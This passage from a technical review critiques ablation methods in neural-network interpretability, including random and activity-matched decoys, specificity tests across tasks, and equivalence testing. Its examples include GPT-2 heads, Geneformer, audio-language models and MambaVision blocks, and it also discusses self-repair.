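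A small p-value is unsurprising here. Huang zeroed each head separately, never five together, and computed every figure above by averaging five single-head effects. The chosen five had the largest effects on one half of the prompts, and the ranking hardly changed on the other half, so their average was almost certain to exceed that of nearly any other five heads, whatever caused the effects. The test rules out luck in choosing the heads, and the gap between 0.412 and 0.051 shows that they differ greatly from their neighbours, but neither result explains why.

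The pool from which decoys are drawn also matters. Huang's random draws could include the five chosen heads, and a rough calculation suggests that those heads account for about half of the random decoys' average effect. This changes little in Huang's study, but the choice of pool affected one result in another paper. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) compared four published circuits with 100 random circuits each. Removing the published circuit did significantly more damage than removing decoys from outside it in all four cases. When the decoys came from the whole model and could share connections with the published circuit, removing the circuit that completes variable names in Python documentation was no longer significantly more damaging.

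### The failed test of specificity

To test whether the heads matter specifically for copying, Huang subtracted their average effect on arithmetic from that on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats, so zeroing these heads worsened arithmetic by about 0.273 nats, two-thirds as much as it worsened copying. For random sets of five heads, the difference averaged 0.011 nats but varied widely, and in 77 of the 1,000 draws it was at least as large as for the chosen heads (p = 0.078).

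Huang ran the experiment again with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to report the result. The chosen heads again beat both sets of decoys with p = 0.001. But the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056 nats, and its p-value rose to 0.274. More data should have made a real but modest preference for copying clearer, so this is fairly good evidence against a stable preference.

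Arithmetic is a weak comparison, though, because GPT-2 small can't do it. Zeroing a head on arithmetic prompts only changes how likely the model is to produce a particular number after an equals sign, so the result doesn't show that these heads serve both copying and arithmetic. A task the model performs well would have been a more informative comparison, but Huang tried no others.

Earlier work on the same model gives another reason for doubt. An induction head finds the previous occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and raises that token's score. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified head 5 of layer 5 and head 9 of layer 6 as induction heads, and *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) adds head 1 of layer 5. None of these is among Huang's five. The nearest match is head 10 of layer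 0, which Wang and colleagues describe as attending loosely to earlier copies of the current token.

Redundancy could explain the absence, since zeroing one induction head may have little effect if several do the same thing. When Wang and colleagues removed all three heads that copy the right name into the answer in their task, other heads took over and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Early heads may have no such backups, and zeroing one also changes what every later head attends to. To separate these effects, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) also uses an ablation that records the attention patterns from an ordinary run and reuses them in the ablated run. Later heads then attend to the same tokens as in the ordinary run, and only the information they collect can change.

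### The second model and the missing ablation

Huang repeated the whole procedure on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads.

| Measure | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying accuracy | 99.5% | 90.0% |
| Arithmetic accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correlation between faulty and correct method | 0.057 | 0.001 |
| Effect of chosen heads on copying (nats) | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Effect of random decoys | 0.029 | 0.080 |
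| Effect of layer-matched decoys | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Copying effect minus arithmetic effect, chosen heads | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| Same difference, random decoys | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| p for specificity | 0.078 | 0.001 |

The faulty method again chose five entirely different heads. This time the chosen heads also passed the specificity test, as arithmetic performance fell by only about 0.09 nats. Huang did not repeat the DistilGPT2 experiment with more prompts, a step that had weakened the GPT-2 result.

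The most serious limitation, which Huang acknowledges, is that the study used only zero ablation. Zero is an unusual output for a head, so a large part of the 0.412 nats could come from giving later layers abnormal input. As with head 3 in Gemma, comparing heads would not reveal this if zeroing were unusually harmful at the chosen heads, which is plausible for heads in the first layer. Mean ablation would have been a quick check, since the entire GPT-2 experiment took about 200 seconds on a computer without a GPU.

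The study also used only one split of the prompts and two models from one family. Huang claims only that the five heads have a replicated effect larger than that of matched decoys, not that they compute induction.

### Circuits for one task, ablated on another

Li and Subramani tested specificity more directly in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which looks at whole circuits instead of single heads. They used six tasks, all of which the models could perform at least somewhat better than chance:

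- two-digit addition
- true-or-false logic
- completing a sentence with the right one of two names
- multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage
- an easier and a harder set of school science questions

The five models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with and without instruction training, and Qwen3-4B.

For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every component by its estimated importance and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the components that made this list for at least half the prompts. They did this with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which use gradients to estimate the effect of patching each component without patching them one by one. They also repeated everything with individual MLP neurons as the components, instead of heads and whole MLP blocks. All ablation tests used 200 separate prompts per task.

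They measured a circuit's necessity by comparing it with a random set:

necessity = (accuracy without a random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

The specificity gap makes the same comparison with the other five tasks' circuits in place of the random set, in percentage points of accuracy.

| Average result | Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
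|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation (points) | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

The first column shows most clearly why random decoys alone are not enough. Removing another task's circuit lowers accuracy almost exactly as much as removing the circuit being tested, but a researcher who ran only the random comparison would probably have concluded that the tested circuit performs the task.

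The circuits behave alike because they contain many of the same parts. Under EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks shared on average 56% of their combined components. The circuits that the two scoring methods found for the same task overlapped by only 23%. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits consisted almost entirely of MLP blocks.

This overlap also undermines the random comparison. The decoy set is supposed to come from outside the circuit and contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit does. But EAP-IG's addition circuit includes 24 of the 26 MLP blocks in Gemma 2 2B and apparently all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B, which leaves too few for a matching decoy. A decoy of equal size must consist largely or wholly of attention heads, so part of the circuit's apparent necessity may only reflect that MLP blocks matter more than heads. The specificity gap avoids this problem because it compares circuits only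 with other circuits.

Using a stricter version of the circuits, Li and Subramani separately ablated the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. For most tasks, this damaged other tasks about as much as the intended one. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy when its components were ablated, while the other tasks lost 25%.

Because the study measures accuracy, floors and ceilings affect some of its results. Gemma 2 2B was barely above chance on the logic task, so ablation had little accuracy to remove. The models completed every two-name sentence correctly, and ablating the neurons shared across those prompts didn't change that. In a related experiment on Gemma 2 2B, removing 256 shared sparse-autoencoder features also left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's most important features lowered the correct name's log-probability by 12 to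 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template and that the features which select the name vary between prompts. They may be right, but accuracy could have stayed at 100% even if removing the shared features made the model less confident.

*Beyond Head Importance* (Yang, Liu and Nie, 2026) found in four video models that removing the attention heads most important for one task can also harm others, even under mean ablation and with the MLP blocks left intact. The study ranked heads by their importance for recognising actions, then replaced the top quarter with their average output. In V-JEPA, this cut accuracy by 34 points on actions, 31 on objects, 31 on the direction of movement and 19 on whether an action succeeded. Replacing the bottom quarter slightly improved all four. Comparing the top and bottom quarters exaggerates the contrast, though,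 because the bottom quarter contains the heads already found least harmful to remove, and a random quarter would include some important ones.

*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Bair and colleagues zeroed many random subsets of heads and used regression to estimate how much each head contributed to the loss in accuracy. Zeroing as few as five of the heads identified for a task, such as mathematics or programming, lowered performance on that task by up to 60% but had little effect on general-knowledge and reading tests. They also found "universal heads", whose removal damaged many tasks at once. If the heads that Huang chose are universal heads, removing them would damage copying more than removing any random decoy, but they would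 still fail the specificity test. Bair and colleagues report that larger models tend to concentrate abilities in fewer heads, but size alone can't explain the failure in GPT-2 small, because the smaller DistilGPT2 passed.

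## Heads in a gene model that mattered less than random heads

A comparison with random heads can also suggest that the chosen heads matter less than the decoys. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports such a result for a model of human cells. Removing up to 50 attention heads that seemed to encode gene regulation caused no significant drop in performance on a prediction task, while removing 20 random heads caused a small but highly significant drop. The random heads may have had more effect because they came from earlier layers.

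### Reading attention as a map of gene regulation

The model was Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene-activity measurements from about 30 million single cells. Its tokens are genes, sorted from most to least active in one cell, and it was trained to fill in hidden genes from the rest of the list. As in BERT, each token can attend to every other token.

Some genes regulate others by producing proteins that switch them on or off. If a model has learned that gene A regulates gene B, it could use A to predict B, and attention between the two might be strong. The papers introducing Geneformer and scGPT, a similar model, presented attention as a way to recover regulatory networks, and later studies used attention weights as stand-ins for regulation. However, attention might also be strong between genes that merely tend to be active together.

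Kendiukhov tested a version of Geneformer with 324 attention heads, 18 in each of 18 layers. He scored each head by how well its attention weights separated gene pairs in TRRUST, a database of known regulatory relationships, from other gene pairs. The score was an AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen known pair has a higher weight than a randomly chosen other pair, so 0.5 is chance. The heads averaged 0.58, and the top five scored between 0.70 and 0.75.

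### Thirteen conditions

The prediction task used data from an experiment that silenced genes one at a time in the K562 leukaemia cell line and recorded which other genes changed their activity. For each of 280 silenced genes, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention score with the silenced one. A second AUROC measured how well this ranking separated the genes that changed from the rest. The intact model averaged 0.704.

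The thirteen conditions are apparently the intact model and twelve ablations, each of which zeroed several heads together:

| Heads removed | Number | Change in AUROC | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest TRRUST scores | 5 | +0.0002 | 0.24 |
| Highest TRRUST scores | 10 | 0.0000 | 0.94 |
| Highest TRRUST scores | 20 | −0.0003 | 0.60 |
| Highest TRRUST scores | 50 | −0.0021 | 0.10 |
| Highest combined scores | 5 | 0.0000 | not given |
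| Highest combined scores | 10 | 0.0000 | not given |
| All heads in layer 14 | 18 | 0.0000 | not given |
| Lowest TRRUST scores | 5 | +0.0025 | 0.005 |
| Lowest TRRUST scores | 10 | +0.0030 | 0.050 |
| Random | 10 | −0.0029 | 0.009 |
| Random | 20 | −0.0071 | below 10⁻⁸ |
| Random | 50 | −0.0002 | 0.35 |

The combined score multiplies a head's TRRUST score by its layer's AUROC on the prediction task.

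Kendiukhov's conclusion that the "regulatory" heads are less causally important than random heads is too strong. Removing 50 random heads lowered the AUROC by only a tenth as much as removing the 50 top-ranked heads. Three of the six random sets caused a significant loss, including one of the three sets from an earlier round of the experiment. The largest loss, 0.0071, was only about 3.5% of the model's margin above chance.

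The very small p-value for 20 random heads comes from comparing the same 280 silenced genes before and after the ablation, so it shows that removing this particular set changed the scores, but not that removing 20 random heads usually does. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that accept speech, applied a similar item-by-item test to random sets of neurons and found 75–95% of them significantly different from other random sets. Treating each set of heads as one observation avoids this problem, but with only one random set of 20, the p-value can't be below 0.5.

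### Checking that the interventions worked

Kendiukhov also tried two other interventions. The first made heads attend equally to every gene, which destroys their attention patterns but still lets them pass on information. Doing this to the top five heads left the AUROC at 0.704, and doing it to the top ten left it at 0.703. The second intervention zeroed MLP outputs. Zeroing the MLP in layer 15, or those in layers 13 to 15, left the AUROC unchanged to four decimal places, while zeroing the one in layer 8 changed it by 0.0053. Kendiukhov describes the layer 8 change as a drop, but if the supplementary table uses the same sign convention as for the removed heads, it was a rise.

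An ablation may have no effect because it barely changes the network. To check for this, Kendiukhov measured how far the uniform-attention and MLP interventions moved the model's internal states in 2,000 cells, using cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point in the same direction. The largest shift for each intervention ranged from 0.023 to 0.190. Making attention uniform in the ten top-ranked heads also moved the model's final output 23 times as far as doing so in ten random heads. Kendiukhov did not report these checks for the main experiment, which zeroed heads.

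The checks show that the network changed, but not that the change could affect the AUROC. The genes were ranked by attention scores, not by Geneformer's final output. The intact model's AUROC of 0.704 matches the one Kendiukhov reports for attention in layer 13, which suggests that the scores came from that layer. If so, removing anything later in the network could not have changed the scores. This would explain why removing every head in layer 14 had exactly zero effect. It would also explain the MLP results, because a layer's MLP runs after its attention. Zeroing the MLPs in layers 13 to 15 left the AUROC unchanged, even though it caused the largest internal shift, 0.190.

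The same problem may affect the comparison between top-ranked and random heads. Agreement with TRRUST tends to rise with depth and peaks in layer 15, so many top-ranked heads may come too late to affect the scores. Random heads come from all 18 layers, 13 of which precede layer 13 (Kendiukhov numbers layers from 0). Drawing decoys from the same layers as the chosen heads, as Huang did in GPT-2, would control for depth. A better experiment would also measure something that every head can influence, such as the model's final output.

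### What the ablation refutes

The ablation refutes the claim that the top-ranked heads are needed for this prediction task. Attention scores predicted which genes would respond to silencing about as well without those heads. This holds even if some of the heads could not affect the scores.

But the task is a poor test of whether the model has learned gene regulation. A gene's variance across cells, which can be calculated without a model, predicted the responses with an AUROC of 0.881. Combining variance with average activity and the share of cells in which a gene goes undetected raised the AUROC to 0.895, and adding attention changed it by −0.0004. Genes that vary a lot are apparently more likely to respond to the silencing of almost any gene, so a ranking can do well without any information about which genes regulate which. Silencing a gene can also affect others indirectly, and TRRUST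 would not list those pairs.

The result therefore leaves open whether Geneformer encodes regulation. Attention in layer 15 separated TRRUST pairs from other pairs with an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.649 for the correlation between genes' activity. When Kendiukhov controlled for that correlation, 97% of the association between attention and TRRUST remained. But in another analysis, controlling for properties of the individual genes removed about 76% of attention's above-chance agreement with TRRUST. Much of the apparent regulatory signal may therefore reflect which genes appear in TRRUST rather than which pairs it links.

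Kendiukhov suggests that the useful computation is spread across many components, possibly in the information that heads pass on rather than in their attention patterns. A follow-up found little support for this, as scores based on the information passed on reached an AUROC of at most 0.587 on the prediction task, against 0.787 for attention weights in the best layer. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that the study has no positive control, meaning a case where the method recovers regulation known to be present, so a null result may reflect a weakness of the method.

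### Matching decoys on activity

Decoys can match the target in number and layer but still differ in how active they are. Zeroing a neuron whose output is already near zero removes almost nothing, so inactive neurons make a weak decoy for active ones. The closest Kendiukhov came to matching activity was a set of heads matched on entropy, a measure of how widely a head spreads its attention. Removing that set lowered the AUROC by 0.0042, but again there was only one such set.

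Zhao and colleagues tested activity matching more thoroughly in October 2026. They gave audio-language models recordings or transcripts of people describing a picture and asked whether the speaker was cognitively healthy or impaired. In each model, they looked for neurons that fired more often for one group than for the other, using 15 recordings per group that the model had classified correctly and confidently. A neuron's selection score was

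score = |P(healthy) − P(impaired)|

where each P is the fraction of tokens at which the neuron's activation is positive. They took the top 0.5% of all neurons in the model's MLPs for each group and called each such set a mask. Zeroing a "healthy" mask should push the model towards answering "impaired", and zeroing an "impaired" mask should do the reverse.

The first test compared each of 24 masks with 20 random sets that had the same number of neurons in every layer. Seven masks had significantly larger effects than the random sets. In one model, Kimi-Audio, zeroing a healthy mask changed 88% of the correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", compared with 16% for random sets.

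The selection score favours neurons with particular activity patterns, which random draws do not reproduce. For the eight masks with the largest effects, the researchers therefore drew 20 further sets of neurons from outside the mask. In each layer, each set matched the mask in the number of neurons, how often their activations were positive, and their average activation. The matching ignored whether a recording came from a healthy or an impaired speaker.

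The table gives the change in the logit difference ("impaired" minus "healthy"), so positive numbers are shifts towards "impaired". The last column gives the average and standard deviation over the 20 decoys.

| Model and input | Mask | Effect of mask | Effect of activity-matched sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni, speech and transcript | healthy | +1.77 | −0.16 ± 0.76 |
| MiniCPM-o, speech | impaired | −2.51 | −0.27 ± 0.95 |
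| MiniCPM-o, speech and transcript | impaired | −2.63 | −0.64 ± 0.86 |
| Kimi-Audio, speech and annotated transcript | healthy | +1.60 | +0.05 ± 0.60 |
| Kimi-Audio, speech and transcript | healthy | +1.46 | −0.05 ± 0.56 |
| MiniCPM-o, speech and annotated transcript | impaired | −1.35 | +0.10 ± 0.49 |
| Qwen3-Omni, speech and transcript | impaired | −0.83 | +1.60 ± 0.83 |
| Kimi-Audio, speech | healthy | +0.79 | +0.15 ± 0.41 |

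The first six masks passed this stricter test, but less convincingly than before. For the top four, the p-value corrected for multiple tests was at most 0.002 against random sets and 0.040 against activity-matched ones. The average effect of the decoys was still usually small, but individual decoys varied much more. The test takes this variation into account by computing

t = (x − ȳ) / (s√(1 + 1/K))

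where x is the mask's effect, ȳ and s are the average and standard deviation of the decoys' effects, and K is the number of decoys. For Kimi-Audio's speech-only mask, in the last row, t is only about 1.5, so it failed. This mask had narrowly failed the test against random sets too.

The impaired mask in Qwen3-Omni had passed the comparison with random sets. It moved the answer towards "healthy", as predicted, but most of the equally active decoys moved it further the other way. Subtracting the decoys' average from the mask's effect gives −2.43, which would look like one of the strongest results in the table. Zhao and colleagues did not count it as a success. When zeroing almost any active neurons shifts the answer this much, a smaller shift from the chosen neurons is weak evidence that they are special.

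Activity-matched decoys can also be too strict. Some of the matched neurons still responded differently to healthy and impaired speakers, so subtracting their effect may remove part of what the researchers wanted to measure. Neurons chosen for their association with properties such as recording length or speech rate also had considerable effects in MiniCPM-o and especially Qwen3-Omni. Zhao and colleagues therefore claim that six masks have more influence than masking equally active neurons, but they don't claim that this influence comes only from the difference between healthy and impaired speakers.

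The masks also don't seem to contain most of the information needed for the diagnosis. For the four main masks, a constant shift in the logit difference across all recordings accounted for 61–91% of the squared change. Zeroing a mask mostly made one answer more likely for everyone and largely preserved the model's ranking of the speakers.

### A matching formula for single features

In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) matched sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons. They studied small networks trained to solve physics equations, such as the heat equation. For each physical quantity, such as the steepness of the solution, they found the feature whose activation tracked it most closely. They removed that feature's contribution and measured the smallest share of the space-time grid that contained 80% of the resulting change. A smaller share means a more localised effect.

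For each target feature t, they gave every other feature k the score

score(k) = |z̄ₖ − z̄ₜ| + | ‖dₖ‖ − ‖dₜ‖ |

where z̄ is a feature's average activation and ‖d‖ is the length of the vector that the feature adds to the network's state. The ten features with the lowest scores served as decoys. In practice, this matches only average activation, because the autoencoder's training fixes the length of every such vector at 1 and the second term is always zero.

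Matching features on average activation is not enough here, because a feature with an activation of 10 at a tenth of the grid points has the same average as one with an activation of 1 everywhere, but a far more localised effect. The network's output is a linear function of the state that the researchers changed, so removing a feature changes the output at each point in proportion to the feature's activation there. The measured footprint therefore depends only on where the feature is active, which the researchers could already see without intervening.

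Patil and colleagues report that the target features beat their decoys in four of six equations. They define the advantage as the target's share of the grid minus the decoys' average share, so a negative number means the target had the more localised effects. But the four results they count as successes are positive, from +0.005 to +0.125, and the other two are −0.025 and −0.013. Unless the definition has its sign reversed, the decoys had the more localised effects in the four equations counted as successes.

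## Removing whole blocks compared with disturbances of the same size

Removing decoy neurons or heads can change the network by a different amount than removing the target, even when the decoys match the target in number, layer and average activity. Kousar and Zia avoided this problem by shuffling the change that the real ablation causes and using the result as a decoy of the same size. In MambaVision, an image classifier, removing a single block did about as much damage as the shuffled change. But removing all the blocks of one type together did far more damage than any matching decoy.

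MambaVision sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. Its last two stages treat an image as a sequence of tokens and use attention blocks and Mamba blocks to move information between tokens. The attention blocks work as in a transformer. The Mamba blocks go through the tokens in order and keep a running summary, and settings that depend on the input control what they add to the summary and what they read from it. The smallest version, MambaVision-T, has six blocks of each type and classifies 82.19% of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images correctly.

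Replacing an attention block's output with its mean lowers accuracy by 0.49 percentage points on average, compared with 0.18 for a Mamba block. The attention blocks may compute something more important, or the network may be more fragile where they write, so that any disturbance of the same size there would lower accuracy by a similar amount. Comparing the two block types can't distinguish these explanations, because within each stage all the Mamba blocks come before all the attention blocks.

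### Building a decoy from the ablation

Let x be a block's output at one token and x̄ its mean, which Kousar and Zia computed for each channel (each number in the vector) over 256 images and all their tokens. Replacing x with x̄ is the same as adding

Δ = x̄ − x

The shuffled decoy adds the same numbers in a different order. The sign-flip decoy keeps the order but reverses the sign of a random half or so of the channels. The same shuffle or set of flips applies to every token and image. Here is an invented example with four channels:

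| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block's output, x | 5 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Change under mean ablation, Δ | −3 | +1 | +2 | +4 |
| Output after mean ablation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Shuffled change | +2 | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| Output with shuffled decoy | 7 | 5 | −5 | 1 |
| Sign-flipped change | −3 | −1 | +2 | −4 |
| Output with sign-flip decoy | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 |

All three changes have the same length, √(9 + 1 + 4 + 16) ≈ 5.5. Mean ablation deletes the block's output for this image, while the shuffled decoy keeps that output and adds an unrelated disturbance to it.

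The sign-flip decoy is weaker because it partly repeats the real ablation. Channels 1 and 3 end at their means, as they do when the block is removed. In the flipped channels, the output becomes 2x − x̄, which doubles its distance from the mean and exaggerates the block's information instead of deleting it. If this decoy did as much damage as the real ablation, part of that damage could come from lost information. Kousar and Zia use it only to check for a flaw in shuffling, which can move large changes into channels that normally vary little. In MambaVision-T, the two decoys ranked the blocks similarly, with a correlation of 0.91.

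Neither decoy produces a natural output, so Kousar and Zia also tried resample ablation, which replaces a block's output with the same block's output on another random image. It ranked the 12 blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did (correlation 0.96), but did significantly more damage at seven of them and significantly less at none. They attribute the extra damage to the larger change in the output. If outputs vary around their mean with variance σ², mean ablation moves the output by about σ, while the difference between two independent outputs is about √2 times as large. But a resampled output also carries false information about the image, which Li and Janson argued does harm of its own, so the extra damage doesn't show that size is what matters.

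### A block that looks important

For each block, the content effect C is the accuracy drop under mean ablation minus the average drop under the decoys. C is positive when mean ablation lowers accuracy more than disturbances of the same size do. The main results average over ten shuffles per block.

Mean ablation of L2B4, the first attention block in the third stage of MambaVision-T, lowers accuracy by 1.13 points. This is the largest drop for any block, so L2B4 would be considered the most important block in an ordinary analysis. But its shuffled decoys lower accuracy by 1.29 points, so C is −0.16, which is not significantly different from zero after correction for testing 12 blocks. C is significantly positive only for the last block, L3B3, where removal lowers accuracy by 0.23 points and the decoys lower it by 0.04.

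The decoys also reproduce the differences between positions. Ablating L2B5, an attention block, changes the residual stream by about the same proportion as ablating L2B1, a Mamba block, but accuracy drops by 0.58 points for L2B5 and 0.08 for L2B1. With shuffled changes, the drops are 0.62 and 0.11. This is good evidence that the gap between the two blocks comes mainly from where they write, though it doesn't establish whether L2B5's position is fragile because of its depth or because an attention block sits there.

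### Testing for equality

Eleven of the 12 blocks in MambaVision-T have no significant content effect, but this doesn't show that the ablation and the decoy do equal damage. A difference can be non-significant because it is tiny or because the data are too few or too variable to detect it. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives the example of two small groups of people whose heart rates differ with p = 0.28. The data can't rule out a difference of more than 3 beats per minute, so it would be wrong to report that heart rate "did not differ".

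Equivalence testing turns the question round. As Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains, no test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but a test can reject effects large enough to matter. The researcher first chooses a margin M, then tests two hypotheses:

- the true effect is M or more
- the true effect is −M or less

If the researcher can reject both the hypothesis that the effect is −M or lower and the hypothesis that it is M or higher, each at the 5% level, they conclude that the effect lies between −M and M. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −M and M. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error at its own end.

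Kousar and Zia set the margin M at 0.10 points after a pilot with one shuffle and before the runs with ten. The content effect C averaged −0.016 points over the 12 blocks of MambaVision-T, with a 90% interval of −0.044 to +0.016. This interval is well inside the margin, so the average content effect is very probably smaller than 0.10 points in either direction. Against the sign-flip decoys, the interval was −0.036 to +0.030.

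An effect can also differ from zero and still count as negligible. In MambaVision-B, the largest of the three versions that Kousar and Zia studied, the average was +0.037, with an interval of +0.016 to +0.058, which excludes zero but stays inside the margin. The margin is a loose test here, though, because removing one block from this model does only 0.11 points of damage on average, and the margin is almost that wide. Content could account for most of the damage and the effect would still count as negligible.

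Positive and negative effects can also cancel in the average. Swin-T, an attention-only image classifier that Kousar and Zia used as a control, only just failed the test, with an interval of +0.02 to +0.12. Yet eight of its 12 blocks had significant content effects, six positive and two negative. Conclusions about individual blocks therefore require the individual results, and in MambaVision-T those are much less precise. The 95% interval for L2B4, for example, runs from −0.305 to −0.003.

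### Whether the test can detect content

The shuffled decoy would be useless if it always did as much damage as the real ablation, but the controls show that it does not. DeiT-Small, the other control, is also built only from attention and MLP layers. Removing attention from its second layer does 9.66 points of damage, compared with 5.44 for the decoys, which is a content effect of 4.2 points. The largest positive effect in Swin-T is 1.0 point.

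| Model | Mean damage from one block (points) | Largest effect, ablation worse | Largest effect, decoy worse | Blocks with a significant effect | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 2 of 12 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 1 of 15 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.01 | 1.25 | 8 of 12 | 0.24 |
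| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 4.22 | 8.75 | 7 of 12 | 0.91 |

The largest difference for any single block is the opposite of what would support a claim about content. In DeiT-Small's first layer, mean ablation lowers performance by 1.4 points and shuffling lowers it by 10.1. Kousar and Zia suggest that shuffling is very damaging in networks where a few channels carry unusually large values.

The first column of figures holds the main caveat. MambaVision's blocks do little damage to begin with, and a block that costs 0.1 points has no room for a positive content effect of 1 point. Kousar and Zia therefore also scale the effects by the damage:

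content share R = √( Σ max(C² − v, 0) / Σ d² )

Here d is a block's accuracy drop under mean ablation, v is the sampling variance of C, and the sums run over a model's blocks. Subtracting v matters because squaring makes random errors of either sign positive. R is 0 if the decoys reproduce every block's damage, and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage.

On this scale, MambaVision-T no longer stands out from Swin-T. Kousar and Zia conclude that MambaVision-T's single-block damage is small and mostly reflects position, and that its content effects, relative to damage, are comparable to Swin-T's.

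That comparison depends on Swin-T's first block. Removing it causes a drop of 6.65 points, of which the decoys reproduce 6.33, and the block accounts for about 70% of the denominator in Swin-T's R. Without that block, the published per-block figures give an R of about 0.43. Kousar and Zia report a similar R of 0.44 for Swin-T's last two stages, which work at the same image resolutions as MambaVision's blocks.

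R also counts negative effects as content. About three quarters of the numerator of R for DeiT-Small comes from the first layer, where the decoy did more damage than ablation. Leaving that layer out lowers R from 0.91 to about 0.46. R therefore measures how far ablation and decoy disagree, not the share of damage that lost content explains.

The number of shuffles also affects the measured content effect. Swin-T's first block had a content effect of +1.65 points with one shuffle and +0.32 with ten. Three blocks of MambaVision-B also appeared to have content effects, but these disappeared with more shuffles.

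### Limits of matching size

*Features that Make a Difference* (2024) disturbed the outputs of MLP layers in language models and found that disturbances of equal size could differ in their effect on the model by up to three orders of magnitude, depending on direction. A positive C may therefore show only that the real ablation happens to push in a sensitive direction. To keep the decoy closer to natural directions, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) removes other sparse-autoencoder features in random order until their combined contribution is about as large as that of the features under test.

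The result for MambaVision also depends on the measure used. In log-probability, almost every block of MambaVision-T has a significant content effect, though none is much above 0.1 nats. The effect for L3B3 has the opposite sign, because its decoys lower the right category's probability more than the ablation does. Kousar and Zia checked the right category's rank among all 1,000 categories, which doesn't change if the model only becomes more or less confident. Ablation and decoys worsened the rank almost equally, so the blocks' particular content seems to affect MambaVision's confidence more than its ordering of the categories.

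The equality can also fail on harder images, even for blocks where it holds on clean ones. On 10,000 images with added random noise, ablating L2B0, the first Mamba block, did 4.1 points more damage than its decoys, compared with a difference of only 0.08 on clean images. For L2B4, the decoys did 4.0 points more damage than the ablation on the noisy images.

### Self-repair

Removing a single block may also have a small effect because the rest of the network makes up for the loss, which researchers call self-repair. In 2022, Wang and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 small, where backup heads took over from the name-copying heads. The researchers suspected that dropout was the cause. This training method randomly switches off parts of a network and might teach it to cope with missing ones.

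In 2023 McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour, which they named the Hydra effect, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be a necessary cause. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the model's preferred answer, and late MLP layers, which normally lower that answer's score, lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

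Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect, which is what its output adds straight to the right token's logit, with the total change after ablation:

self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

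Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation, the step in which the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before computing the logits. A head whose output points in a similar direction to the other components' outputs increases that size. Without the head, the model divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains even if no other component takes over the head's function.

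*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) disputes that backups switch on at all. The researchers asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers moved these neurons' signal in steps from its normal value to its value on the opposite statement, instead of deleting it, and measured how much other parts of the model contributed at each step.

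Most parts changed roughly in a straight line as the signal was reduced, whereas a dormant backup should stay flat until the signal is nearly gone and then rise. Of the 81 parts that the neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those worked against the neurons. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these "counterweights" oppose the signal all the time, so deleting it only leaves them unopposed. Seven of the ten heads they could test in GPT-2's name-choosing circuit fitted the same pattern.

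The evidence covers one main task and a limited range of signals. The researchers fitted lines to three steps, and these predicted the two steps in between fairly well, but other smooth curves might have done so too. On either account, the drop after a single ablation understates the removed part's contribution.

### Removing all blocks of one type

If MambaVision's blocks acted independently, removing six at once would lower the score by about as much as the six separate removals added together. In MambaVision-T, the drops from removing the Mamba blocks separately add up to 1.06 points, but removing all six at once lowers the score by 3.90 points, 3.7 times as much. For the attention blocks, the separate drops add up to 2.96 points and the joint drop is 20.58 points, 7.0 times as much. Across the three model sizes, the ratio of the joint drop to the sum of the separate drops ranges from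 3.7 to 8.4.

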